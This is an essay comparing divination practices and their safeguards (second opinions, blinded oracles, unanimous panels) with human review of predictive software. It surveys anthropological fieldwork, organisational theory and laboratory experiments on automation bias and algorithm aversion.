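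Later writers have stressed the value of reaching any decision at all. The historian G. E. R. Lloyd suggested that the chief role of a prediction may be to resolve indecision. Michael Jackson found that diviners among the Kuranko of Sierra Leone give clients provisional certainty and prescribe a sacrifice that gets them to act again. Zeitlyn, who collects these views, also cites David Ratzan's argument that oracles in Roman Egypt made long-distance trade easier by helping traders overcome distrust.

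A verdict can serve this purpose without being accurate, but probably not if nobody believes it. Hong and Henrich (2021) make this their main objection in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*. A Greek general could use an omen to encourage his soldiers only because many of them thought omens were valid. They also point to behaviour that makes little sense unless people want correct information. Greek generals repeated their divinations before important decisions, even after getting the answer they wanted, which is a poor way to boost morale. The Tiv of Nigeria were satisfied only when at least four signs agreed. Clients in many societies pay more for diviners with good records.

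Fieldwork among the Nuosu gives further reason to doubt that clients consult diviners for comfort. Several of Hong and Henrich's friends there were reluctant to consult a diviner because they feared a bad diagnosis, and some commercial diviners predict the age at which a client will die without being asked. Clients who suspect a diviner of softening bad news tell him to hide nothing.

Martin Holbraad, an anthropologist who has studied Ifá in Cuba, objects to this approach. Replying to a similar proposal, he wrote that if divination is a technique for gaining information about the world, it is "an astonishingly bad one". He concluded that it must be wrong to treat diviners as people trying to provide accurate information. His objection appeals to the principle of charity, since an interpretation that makes intelligent people look like incompetent scientists has probably misunderstood what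 they are doing.

Hong replies that people everywhere keep some practices that work badly, often because they learned them from others. This seems right, if incomplete. European doctors bled their patients for centuries, and they were trying to cure them. A method's poor results are therefore weak evidence about what its users want from it. Holbraad's charitable reading also has a drawback, because it sets aside the Nuosu's own explanation of why they go to a diviner.

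Repeated divination is weaker evidence than Hong and Henrich suggest, however, because clients can stop when they get a favourable result. A Yi diviner reads the bubbles around an egg yolk in water and recommends an animal to sacrifice. A sceptical client can then have a second diviner burn a sheep's shoulder blade and read the cracks to check whether that animal will satisfy the spirit. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the process until they are favourable. A favourable reading therefore precedes every sacrifice made after this check, even if the cracks are random. In a related Nuosu method that uses a carved twig, an unfavourable sign usually leads to a more valuable offering. These checks show that clients want confirmation, but they cannot show whether the animal is the right one.

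Clients may well want both to learn the truth and to settle the matter. Park's account explains why a family would accept one public answer, and Hong and Henrich's explains why they worry about which diviner gives it.

### How an inaccurate method keeps its reputation

If clients care about accuracy, they should eventually notice that the method fails. Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work. The average answer was 64%, 83% gave a figure above one half, and only 9% said never. Some may have understated their belief because they were talking to a Han Chinese researcher from the United States.

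To explain such confidence, Hong and Henrich simulated a population whose members each estimate how often a method succeeds. The model represents each person's belief as a beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1. Its parameters, α and β, measure the evidence for and against the method, and its mean is α/(α + β). People update their beliefs using their own consultations, other people's reports and consultations they observe. They count an illness that would have passed anyway as a success, because they do not check whether the method beats chance.

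Strong prior belief slows this learning. A person who starts with α = 20 and β = 1, an estimate of 95%, and then sees one success and nine failures will lower the estimate to 21/31, or 68%. Someone who started with α = 1 and β = 1 would be at 17% after the same ten cases. Each new generation in the simulation starts from the original prior, so experience never fully removes its effect. When the method really worked 10% of the time, average belief settled at 11% with a weak favourable prior, 22% with a stronger one and 34% with the strongest.

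Explaining failures away need not be irrational. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) discusses Gershman's proposal that a person with a very strong prior belief in a ritual should, by the ordinary rules of probability, look for an additional cause when it fails. If rain does not come, such a person finds it more plausible that somebody broke a taboo than that rainmaking does not work. The Zande remark about a tired oracle is reasonable in the same way if one already trusts oracles.

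Beliefs also drift upwards when people fail to report failures. If a method succeeds at rate r and a share θ of its failures goes unreported, then:

apparent success rate = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − θ))

An oracle that is right half the time appears to be right 71% of the time if 60% of its failures go unreported. If 44% go unreported, it appears to be right 64% of the time, which matches the Yi average. This match is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real share of unreported failures and the Yi were judging cures as well as answers. Hong and Henrich give several reasons to expect some failures to go unreported. People remember cases that confirm what they believe, diviners advertise their successes, and where everyone relies on divination, reporting a failure may seem to violate local norms.

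The Nuosu sessions show how a diviner's wrong guess can be explained away before anyone reports it as a failure. Hong and Henrich recorded 23 consultations in which a diviner read an egg. In 17 of them the diviner named symptoms, and clients confirmed 46% of these on average. In 10 of the 12 sessions held at market stalls and similar places, the diviner also described the client's family or home, and clients confirmed 55% of these descriptions. Many of the guesses were safe, such as headaches. If a client denied that a relative had lost a young child, the diviner might say that an aborted pregnancy counted, or that the death was still to come. Clients may also hesitate to contradict a diviner in front of onlookers, and their agreement was the only measure of success.

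These guesses matter because the client can check them. He cannot check whether a dead uncle's ghost is causing his headache, but he knows whether he has a headache. If the diviner gets that right, he trusts the claim about the ghost too. One 24-year-old man saw through such guesses. He told the researchers that a diviner might say there are red clothes in your house, but "Who doesn't have red clothes!"

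The model's third mechanism is imitation. A person consults a diviner when the estimated chance of success, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the cost. If recovery is worth ten times the fee, anyone who thinks the diviner has more than a 10% chance of success should pay. Neighbours see the payment but not the client's doubt, and may conclude that the client is convinced. Consulting a diviner is therefore poor evidence of trust, and the same is true of staff who consult a risk score. The simulation shows that these mechanisms could keep an inaccurate method in use, but not how much each contributes in Sichuan or anywhere else.

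### Precautions against the diviner

People who trust divination often distrust individual diviners. Many of Evans-Pritchard's Zande acquaintances thought a few practitioners were reliable and most were quacks. Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 Wa and Yi villagers, and 96% said some diviners were better than others. Villagers compared seeing a second diviner to seeing a second doctor, and felt more confident when both diviners gave the same diagnosis.

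In the Mandara Mountains of Cameroon and Nigeria, where the diviners are smiths, Walter van Beek found that clients withhold information to test the smith and to limit his influence over them. This protects them from a diviner who only repeats their suspicions in more impressive language. They also often seek a second opinion, sometimes straight after the first smith recommends a treatment.

Suzette Heald, whose work Zeitlyn summarises, reports that the Gisu of Uganda have a stricter rule for witchcraft, their most serious accusation. Three independent diviners must agree before anyone counts as a witch. Clients also prefer distant diviners who have not heard about the case. Gisu diviners work only in private, and many sessions end without naming a culprit or a remedy. Heald saw little of the social healing that other anthropologists attribute to divination. Suspicions stayed "hidden in the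 heart" until the next misfortune revived them. Her account also poses a problem for Boyer's second argument. A diviner's detachment may make a verdict believable, but neighbours cannot agree on the verdict and settle a dispute if only the client has heard it.

The Nankani of northern Ghana go further in keeping the diviner ignorant. According to Aaron Denham, a client assigns one possible answer to each of two sticks and sends a relative with them to ask a distant diviner which stick is correct. Neither the relative nor the diviner knows what the sticks stand for, so the diviner can't favour an answer and the relative can't reveal one by a glance. Zeitlyn notes that the Greek oracle at Dodona used versions of the same technique.

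In a damaged cuneiform text that scholars call *The Sin of Sargon*, the Assyrian king Sennacherib (ruled 704 to 681 BC) says he asked diviners which offence against the gods had caused his father, Sargon II, to die on campaign. The diviners, who read the entrails of sheep, were divided into groups that could not approach or speak to one another, and the groups gave the same answer. Many historians think a later writer composed the text in the king's name. If so, it is better evidence that Assyrians understood the point of separating diviners than that Sennacherib separated them.

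The Nankani say their sticks prevent spirit children, beings they believe are born into human families, from interfering with the result, so these arrangements are not always signs of scepticism. Matthews, in *Comparative Perspectives on Divination and Ontology*, observes that when people attribute a verdict to gods or spirits, they open the possibility that those beings are deceiving them. A Nankani client can trust the diviner completely and still need to keep the question secret. The procedure would also block a dishonest diviner, even if its users don't intend it to.

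### What agreement can prove

Separating the diviners rules out collusion as an explanation for their agreement, but it leaves others. Diviners who have learned the same rules will read the same entrails in the same way. Three Gisu diviners who have heard the same gossip may name the same woman without meeting, so there is good reason to prefer distant ones. Sennacherib's diviners all served one king, and each group could guess on its own what he hoped to hear.

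Even when diviners' errors are independent, agreement only amplifies the information each diviner already has. The table applies to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely to be true, and to three diviners who are equally accurate whichever answer is true.

| Accuracy of each diviner | All three agree | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 23% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
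| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |

When three fairly good diviners agree, they are very likely to be right. Agreement among three who guess at random is no more reliable than one diviner's answer, and three who lean towards the wrong answer are even more likely to be wrong when they agree. The client sees only that they agree, which happens about equally often in the first three rows. No panel could do well on the question the Gisu asked, because nobody can harm a neighbour by witchcraft and so every unanimous accusation is false.

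The Gisu rule can still protect people. If each diviner accused at random half the time, a single consultation would condemn half of all suspects, while requiring three out of three diviners to accuse would condemn one in eight. The protection depends on counting the diviners who disagree. An accuser who could ignore them and keep consulting diviners until three had accused the suspect would always succeed, after six visits on average.

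The two sticks prevent manipulation more thoroughly, and for that reason they leave no room for judgment. A diviner who knows the family might have noticed that the sick child drinks from a fouled well, but he cannot use that knowledge to choose between two unmarked sticks, so his answer can be no better than a coin toss. He is independent of the client's opinion but has no evidence. In the blinded second reviews that some institutions have tried, the reviewer does not see the model's output but, unlike the diviner, still has the file.

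None of these checks compares verdicts with what later happened. Clients who move from one diviner to another are ranking diviners, and they assume that the good ones can divine. To test that assumption, they would need an alternative method and a record of how patients fared under each. Hospitals have given the Yi and the Wa something close to an alternative. Many villagers told Hong and Henrich that they preferred modern treatment because it works and because a scan lets a doctor see what is wrong. But most Nuosu still go to an egg diviner first, and a local doctor complained that patients arrive late, sometimes after appendicitis has become acute.

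## Theories that compare oracles, organisational ceremony and prediction software

Several scholars have used fieldwork like this to explain how people treat predictive software. They agree that somebody has to interpret a model's output, as a diviner has to read the cards or the entrails. But they compare different people to the diviner, and so draw attention to different people's judgment.

### Who plays the diviner

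*Reducing the contingency of the world* (Larsson and Viktorelius, 2022) bases its comparison on fieldwork in a cargo-shipping project. Developers trained a machine-learning system on past voyages and weather to predict how a ship would behave, so that crews could save fuel and still arrive on time. One developer described the system to customers as "automagic" and a "crystal ball". A manager disliked such talk because he thought customers already expected too much.

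Here the data experts are the diviners. They know little about sailing, but they turn a question about a voyage into variables and turn the resulting numbers back into advice. The crew are well-informed clients, and the system's estimates often contradicted what they knew from handling ships. When a prediction disappointed users, people sometimes blamed the model's design and sometimes blamed the crew for using the tool incorrectly. The project team also worried about faked signals, which Larsson and Viktorelius liken to the hostile magic that people elsewhere blame when a ritual fails. Any of these explanations may be true, and they resemble excuses for an oracle only if nobody checks them.

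In *The Age of Digital Divination*, published in Sapiens, the anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas compares a judge who consults a computer about bail with one who consults a poisoned chicken about adultery. In his comparison, the developers are the diviners, and the judge is a client who cannot easily check their work. Lazaro's *Algorithmic Divination* (2023) also treats developers as diviners, because they have the authority to interpret predictions that outsiders find opaque.

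CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay by Carlson, Wilenius and Corliss, emphasises the software more. Hunters who read the cracks in a burnt caribou shoulder blade do not have to answer personally for where they hunt, and the essay argues that algorithms relieve people of responsibility in the same way. But "technical elites", it says, still decide what counts as an input and what the output means. One of them, a Japanese bioinformatician, built a model to predict patients' diagnosis, age and sex from chest X-rays because a public collection of X-rays came with those labels.

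Some people also use software for actual divination. In *Interpretive Cultures*, Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026) interviewed tarot readers who draw cards and ask a chatbot to interpret them.

| Account | Diviner | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Larsson and Viktorelius | Data experts | Ship's crew |
| Lazaro | Developers | Institutions that act on predictions |
| Sapiens | Developers | Judge |
| CASTAC | Technical elites, using an impersonal procedure | People who act on the result |
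| Prock and colleagues | Chatbot and user together | User |

None of these accounts treats an official who reviews predictions as the diviner. If she is a client, the question is whether she takes a client's precautions, such as getting a second opinion or asking questions whose answers she already knows. If she is a diviner, her freedom to interpret the prediction and her ability to present the verdict as somebody else's matter more. The hotline supervisor in Allegheny County is both, because she consults a score that other people designed and then makes a decision that a family has to live with. A study of her role therefore has to cover both the designers' choices and whatever she adds.

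In a comment on the CASTAC essay, Zeitlyn asks what clients do with the advice they receive. Advice can help people work out what they want even if they reject it. A reviewer might likewise read a file more closely because its score surprised her, and then override the score.

### Ceremony without an oracle

Organisational theory can explain empty review without reference to divination. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and government offices keep unproven procedures because these make them look rational and responsible to the people whose support they need. In their example, a doctor has to treat a sick worker by accepted methods, and whether the treatment works is less important. Following an accepted method also protects the organisation against charges of negligence.

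These procedures often suit the work badly, so organisations let the work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and avoid inspecting it closely. Hospitals try to ignore their cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Staff assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and outside bodies such as accreditors accept credentials at face value.

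A review gate could easily work like this. The law requires a person to approve each output, and the institution can prove that a qualified person did so without knowing how many errors she caught. But decoupling at a gate can take two opposite forms. One reviewer signs without reading the file, which is ceremonial review. Another may exercise a great deal of judgment but ignores the score and decides as she did before the model was introduced, while the records show that her office uses a modern tool. The theory is better at explaining why an institution would not know which of these reviewers it employs than why reviewers defer.

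Meyer and Rowan expect less ceremony where outsiders can easily evaluate the results. A shipping company can compare fuel bills, but a child-welfare office cannot easily learn what happened to the children in the reports it closed. Empty review should therefore have been likely at the hotline, yet its workers responded to evidence that the faulty scores did not reflect. Meyer and Rowan's theory can account for this, because they also argue that people who support an organisation's façade commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory compatible with both careful and careless review.

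Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to keep inspectors away, but Michael Power, who studies accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing had spread through British public life. He argued that auditors often checked an organisation's own systems of control rather than the work itself. An auditor who checked human review of model predictions this way would confirm that reviewers had completed their training and signed every case, but would never reopen a file. Power also thought that auditing could change how people work. For example, if reviewers must justify each override in writing but can approve with a click, they have a reason to approve that is unrelated to the case.

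### Who takes the blame

The CASTAC essay describes algorithms that take responsibility away from people. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the reverse, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, although a pilot has to lower it to recover from a stall. The plane eventually tilted so steeply that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned,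 as if lowering it were a mistake. American headlines focused on the pilots. Further down, one typical report mentioned that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. They had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Early coverage blamed human error there too.

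Elish also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiry, so journalists did not have to guess who was responsible.

The Mambila make a similar distinction when they blame the operator for a wrong answer from the vine but not for one from the crab. A review gate makes a model more like the vine, because it gives somebody the power to change the answer. A reviewer with an override button can be blamed even if she has two minutes for each case and cannot see the model's inputs. This may reconcile the two accounts, because the institution can cite the impersonal score as long as a decision stands and blame the person who approved it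 once it fails publicly. Lazaro finds the same arrangement in antiquity, when people preserved the gods' honour by blaming the interpreter for wrong verdicts.

Elish chose prominent accidents, so her cases show that this transfer of blame happens, but not how often. The pilots in those cases also had only minutes to act. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for approving an obvious error if she had the whole file, enough time and real authority.

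### Where the analogy fails

An old argument about divination helps to distinguish models from oracles. Lazaro takes it from a treatise Cicero wrote in 44 BC, which discusses "artificial" divination, the reading of signs by a learned technique, as opposed to dreams or possession. In it, Cicero's brother Quintus defends divination, arguing that people should examine results, not causes. He says that nobody knows how frogs foresee rain, but their croaking is still a useful sign. Marcus, who argues against divination, asks what could connect a cleft in an animal's liver with the discovery of treasure.

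Lazaro compares Quintus to the enthusiasts for big data who say that a prediction needs no explanation as long as it works. That standard is reasonable if somebody keeps a full record. Marcus makes the more damaging objection that his brother Quintus offers a collection of stories, some of which may be "true by accident" and others invented. Developers can meet this objection by testing a model on cases it has not seen and counting every miss. An oracle that answers at random has about one chance in 5,000 of getting at least 18 of 20 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions right. A model with 90% accuracy will do so about two-thirds of the time.

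Models can pass such tests because their inputs are related to the question. Prock and colleagues point out that shuffling the cards deliberately cuts any causal link between the question and the answer, whereas a clinician's evidence comes from the patient. A family's earlier reports also have some bearing on a child's safety. Larsson and Viktorelius accept this difference and conclude that machine learning is better equipped than magic to reduce uncertainty. They also warn that predictions can go badly wrong in weather missing from the training data. Knowing the cause of a pattern would help a crew see when the pattern no longer holds.

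The CASTAC essay plays this difference down, arguing that accuracy is not at stake in divination and that the accuracy of Covid predictions mattered much less than the search for consensus and hope. The claim about Covid is hard to accept for models that predicted how ill individual patients would become, since a wrong forecast could have changed somebody's treatment. The claim about divination fits poorly with the Nuosu clients who tell diviners not to soften bad news.

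Even accurate prediction software resembles oracles and organisational ceremony in some ways. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford argue that when people credit a system with superhuman accuracy and nobody can fully explain how it works, the combination shields its creators from accountability. A good record could therefore make a model's errors harder to challenge. Test results are also weak evidence of a model's accuracy in live cases where nobody learns the outcome.

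The second difference is scale. A Mambila diviner who misreads a card misleads one family, but a faulty rule in a model affects everyone whose file has the same feature. Both Sapiens and Lazaro treat this as a major difference, since a model trained on records of past discrimination can repeat it across a whole population. Lazaro also cites findings that automated lending systems discriminate about 40% less than human loan officers, so wide use of a model may still reduce the total harm, though it can also concentrate it. An applicant whom one loan officer treats unfairly can try another bank, as a Gisu client can visit a distant diviner, but that doesn't help if every bank uses the same model. Repetition may also help reviewers notice that a model keeps making the same error, which developers can then correct for everyone, while a diviner has no way to correct the crab.

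Finally, diviners and clients usually choose the question together, whereas a reviewer works with a question that others have set. Wong and Bi changed their line of questioning when the answers conflicted. The hotline supervisor needs to know whether the child is in danger now, but she receives an answer to only one fixed question, how likely a later removal is. Chatbot users have more freedom to choose their questions. The CASTAC essay describes programmers who consulted ChatGPT much as they would a senior colleague while translating code between programming languages. A reviewer who can rephrase a request until she likes the draft is in a position more like Wong and Bi's than the supervisor's.

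### Predictions that evidence could refute

Boyer's ostensive detachment suggests that review will look most authoritative where the reviewer's own contribution is least visible. Many tarot users seem to react this way. Prock and colleagues write that these users find a reading believable because they did not consciously choose it. If the same holds for reviews of model predictions, parents should accept an investigation more readily when told that a supervisor confirmed the score than when told that she weighed the file and adjusted the score. Researchers could test this by describing identical decisions in both ways and comparing parents' reactions.

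Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests the opposite, because a qualified professional is herself a source of legitimacy. The result may depend on whether people suspect the software or suspect officials of prejudice, since they may prefer whichever they distrust less. The prediction would be wrong if even people who distrust officials had more confidence in decisions that a supervisor had visibly changed.

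A second prediction is that discretion will move to earlier steps, such as choosing the inputs and setting thresholds. Suppose a hotline receives 10,000 reports a year, spread evenly over scores from 1 to 20, and by default investigates those scoring 18 or above. Supervisors see 1,500 of these a year and override a quarter of them, or 375. If a committee lowers the threshold by one point, it changes the default for another 500 reports in a single meeting. Less conspicuous choices can also matter. On the shipping project, data experts had to decide which recorded values were faulty and remove them.

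To test this, researchers would need records from before and after a model's introduction. If the prediction is right, reviewers' decisions on similar cases should become more alike, and managers and developers should spend more effort on disputes about thresholds and data. The prediction would be wrong if reviewers still differed as much as before and nobody used the earlier steps to influence the results. A threshold that officials set once and never revisit would not confirm it, because officials also wrote rules before they had models.

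The third prediction is that institutions will under-record failures. Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to keep performance data out of sight, and the Sapiens essay adds that companies selling predictions have a reason to play down their mistakes. Suppose an office approves 10,000 outputs and its log lists 50 errors, which makes the process look 99.5% accurate. Independent reviewers re-examine 500 randomly chosen approved cases and find 25 errors. The true total is probably near 500, so the log omits about nine in ten errors. If the log and the sample roughly agreed, the prediction would fail for that office.

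A gap alone would not prove that anyone had ignored an error, because some errors are hard to notice at the time. Errors that staff noticed are better evidence. Researchers could trace whether the office logged them and whether it attributed them to the model or to how someone used it. They should also check whether the office logged mistakes before it adopted the model, since an office that never recorded its staff's errors would show a gap with or without the software.

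## Laboratory experiments on deference to automated advice

An office's log may list few errors because there were few or because staff missed most of them. Laboratory researchers can tell the difference because they choose cases with known answers and usually write the wrong advice themselves, so they can measure both the catch rate and the false override rate. However, their participants are mostly students, paid volunteers or doctors reading old files, and nobody is harmed if a participant gets a case wrong.

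Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. People may act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook something because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both in a simulated cockpit in the 1990s. Students performed a simplified flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but the students also had gauges that were always right. Those with the computer missed events when it gave no alert, and they carried out recommendations that the gauges contradicted. Students without the computer monitored the instruments better.

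Errors of omission are easy to neglect because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. When staff review only the cases that a model flags, nobody examines the others.

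### Planting wrong advice

Participants in a typical experiment first see a run of correct advice, so that they come to trust the system. The researchers then mix wrong advice into the later cases and compare how accurate participants are when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

Scoring the results is harder than it looks. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, the researchers counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But some trainees might have made the same mistake with no suggestion at all. The effect of the advice is the difference between two rates:

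effect of wrong advice = P(wrong answer with the advice) − P(same wrong answer without it)

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. For those scans, the table counts the readings with and without AI in which the reader recorded any suspicion of an aneurysm.

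| Readers | Suspicion without AI | Suspicion with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The last column shows 23 false suspicions in the inexperienced group and 11 in the very experienced group. Subtracting the false suspicions in the unaided readings leaves 12 and none, respectively, that can be attributed to the software.

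### Radiologists and false ratings

The best-known experiment of this kind had a much worse result for experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

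| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Overall, on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the first percentage holds for the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40 images. A reader who approved every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group did as well as that. The inexperienced readers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and wrongly changed about a fifth of the correct ones.

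The very experienced readers had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, but there were only five of them. Every reading came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided performance to compare against. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult even without a suggestion.

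Following the suggestions may also have been reasonable. Suppose a radiologist starts with no opinion of the software and then sees ten suggestions that all look right. By the arithmetic that Hong and Henrich used for the beliefs of diviners' clients, she could estimate its accuracy at 11/12, or about 92%. Suppose also that she is right 80% of the time on her own, that the answer is yes or no, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. At that estimated accuracy, the software is right in 73% of disagreements, so an unsure reader has good reason to accept its answer. At the software's true accuracy on the last 40 images, 70%, her own answer is right in 63% of disagreements, but she could learn that the rate had changed only by noticing the errors. Planted errors can therefore make sensible trust look like bias, though this reasoning doesn't excuse a reader who ignores a clear image.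 Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use.

The two radiology experiments found different results on whether long experience protects a reader from following wrong AI advice. The difference may come from the kind of task. An AI mark on a brain scan points to one place in one vessel, where an expert can recognise a harmless variant. A suggested BI-RADS category summarises the whole image, so checking it means doing the rating again. Sánchez proposes something similar for medicine in general, that AI helps most where a doctor can easily check its output, but calls this an untested hypothesis. The difference could also be due to chance, since both experiments had few very experienced readers.

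*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, while the other group's suggestions contained serious errors in three of six written cases. The physicians exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately, even though using the model was optional. Their training evidently did not make them immune, but Sánchez notes that the trial could not show whether it helped at all because there were no untrained physicians for comparison.

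This deference may also have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. If people defer to any confident adviser, replacing the model with a senior colleague would not solve the problem.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reached a similar conclusion about public-sector decisions, and also found a different kind of deference. In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

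The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this and also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for accepting advice that agrees with a stereotype and questioning advice that doesn't.

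The 1,345 civil servants in their third experiment did not show the pattern, and they too gave the algorithm no special deference. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. Officials may also differ from the public for other reasons, or the effect in the second experiment may be less stable than it looked. The experiments can't separate these explanations, so they are reasonable evidence that ordinary people sometimes adhere selectively, but weak evidence that officials do.

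Selective adherence is hard to see in the usual figures. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong predictions of poor performance about majority teachers and 30 of 100 about minority teachers. Her overall catch rate of 45% might satisfy an auditor, but her review has made the results less equal than the model's errors alone would have. She also passes a simple test of responsiveness, since her decisions depend on something other than the model's output. An institution would have to calculate the catch rate for each group to notice the disparity.

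### Monitors with nothing to add

Reviewers can also intervene often without improving the result. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, recruited 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended percentile from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources' recommendations were almost identical, and participants knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

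Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged. The other 184 acted as monitors and could adjust it. The recommended number was already filled in for them, which made approval easy, but they changed it 63% of the time. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not change the recommendation.

The monitors also changed the least accurate quarter of recommendations slightly less often than the rest (60% versus 64%). When they changed one of the least accurate recommendations, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, although all of these were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Most of the error would have remained even if every change had gone in the right direction.

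Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but it is hard to see how they could have succeeded. They had the same nine facts as the model, so they could not have told which students with unpromising profiles had done brilliantly in the test. Nothing on the screen contradicted the recommendation, so approving it was not automation bias in the strict sense. The monitors were as likely to change the model's number as the other person's, but when they made a change, they moved the model's number by about 0.9 percentile less.

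The experiment shows the effects of a badly designed review process more than human weakness. A reviewer who has no evidence beyond what the model used, and no better way of weighing it, can only add noise. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had evidence the model did not use, because they heard the call itself.

Adding the monitors made people more willing to accept the system. When participants could not adjust the model's result, they chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time. When they could, that figure rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in the predictions they submitted. The vast majority also said that a person should almost always monitor algorithms used for important decisions. However, the review made the model's results slightly worse, so its overall effect was close to what Green suspects of oversight policies generally.

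### When people reject good advice

In other experiments, people ignored a model they should have followed. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes in its forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than the person. Dietvorst and his colleagues thought that people forgive a person's errors more easily than a machine's.

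Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse in six experiments. Lay people gave an estimate, received advice, and could then revise their answer. Researchers measure the influence of the advice as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. In laboratory experiments, participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people.

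The findings called "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it err. Sele and Chugunova note that participants in the same research who had no such feedback either had no preference or favoured the algorithm. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. In one of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm over another person, though the algorithm's performance was almost perfect. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate, as one might expect, since people usually give anyone's advice less weight than their own opinion.

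Logg and colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and that this made the professionals less accurate. In their later work, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

A reviewer in a real approval process meets several of these conditions at once. She is an expert, she compares the model's output with her own opinion, and over the months she will hear about some of the model's failures, all of which should make her sceptical. She can also change the output, which should make her more comfortable with it. If she rarely learns how her own overrides turned out, she will see the model's mistakes more clearly than her own. We can't predict from these conditions whether she will defer too much or too little, and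 a policy designed to prevent only one of these mistakes could easily encourage the other.

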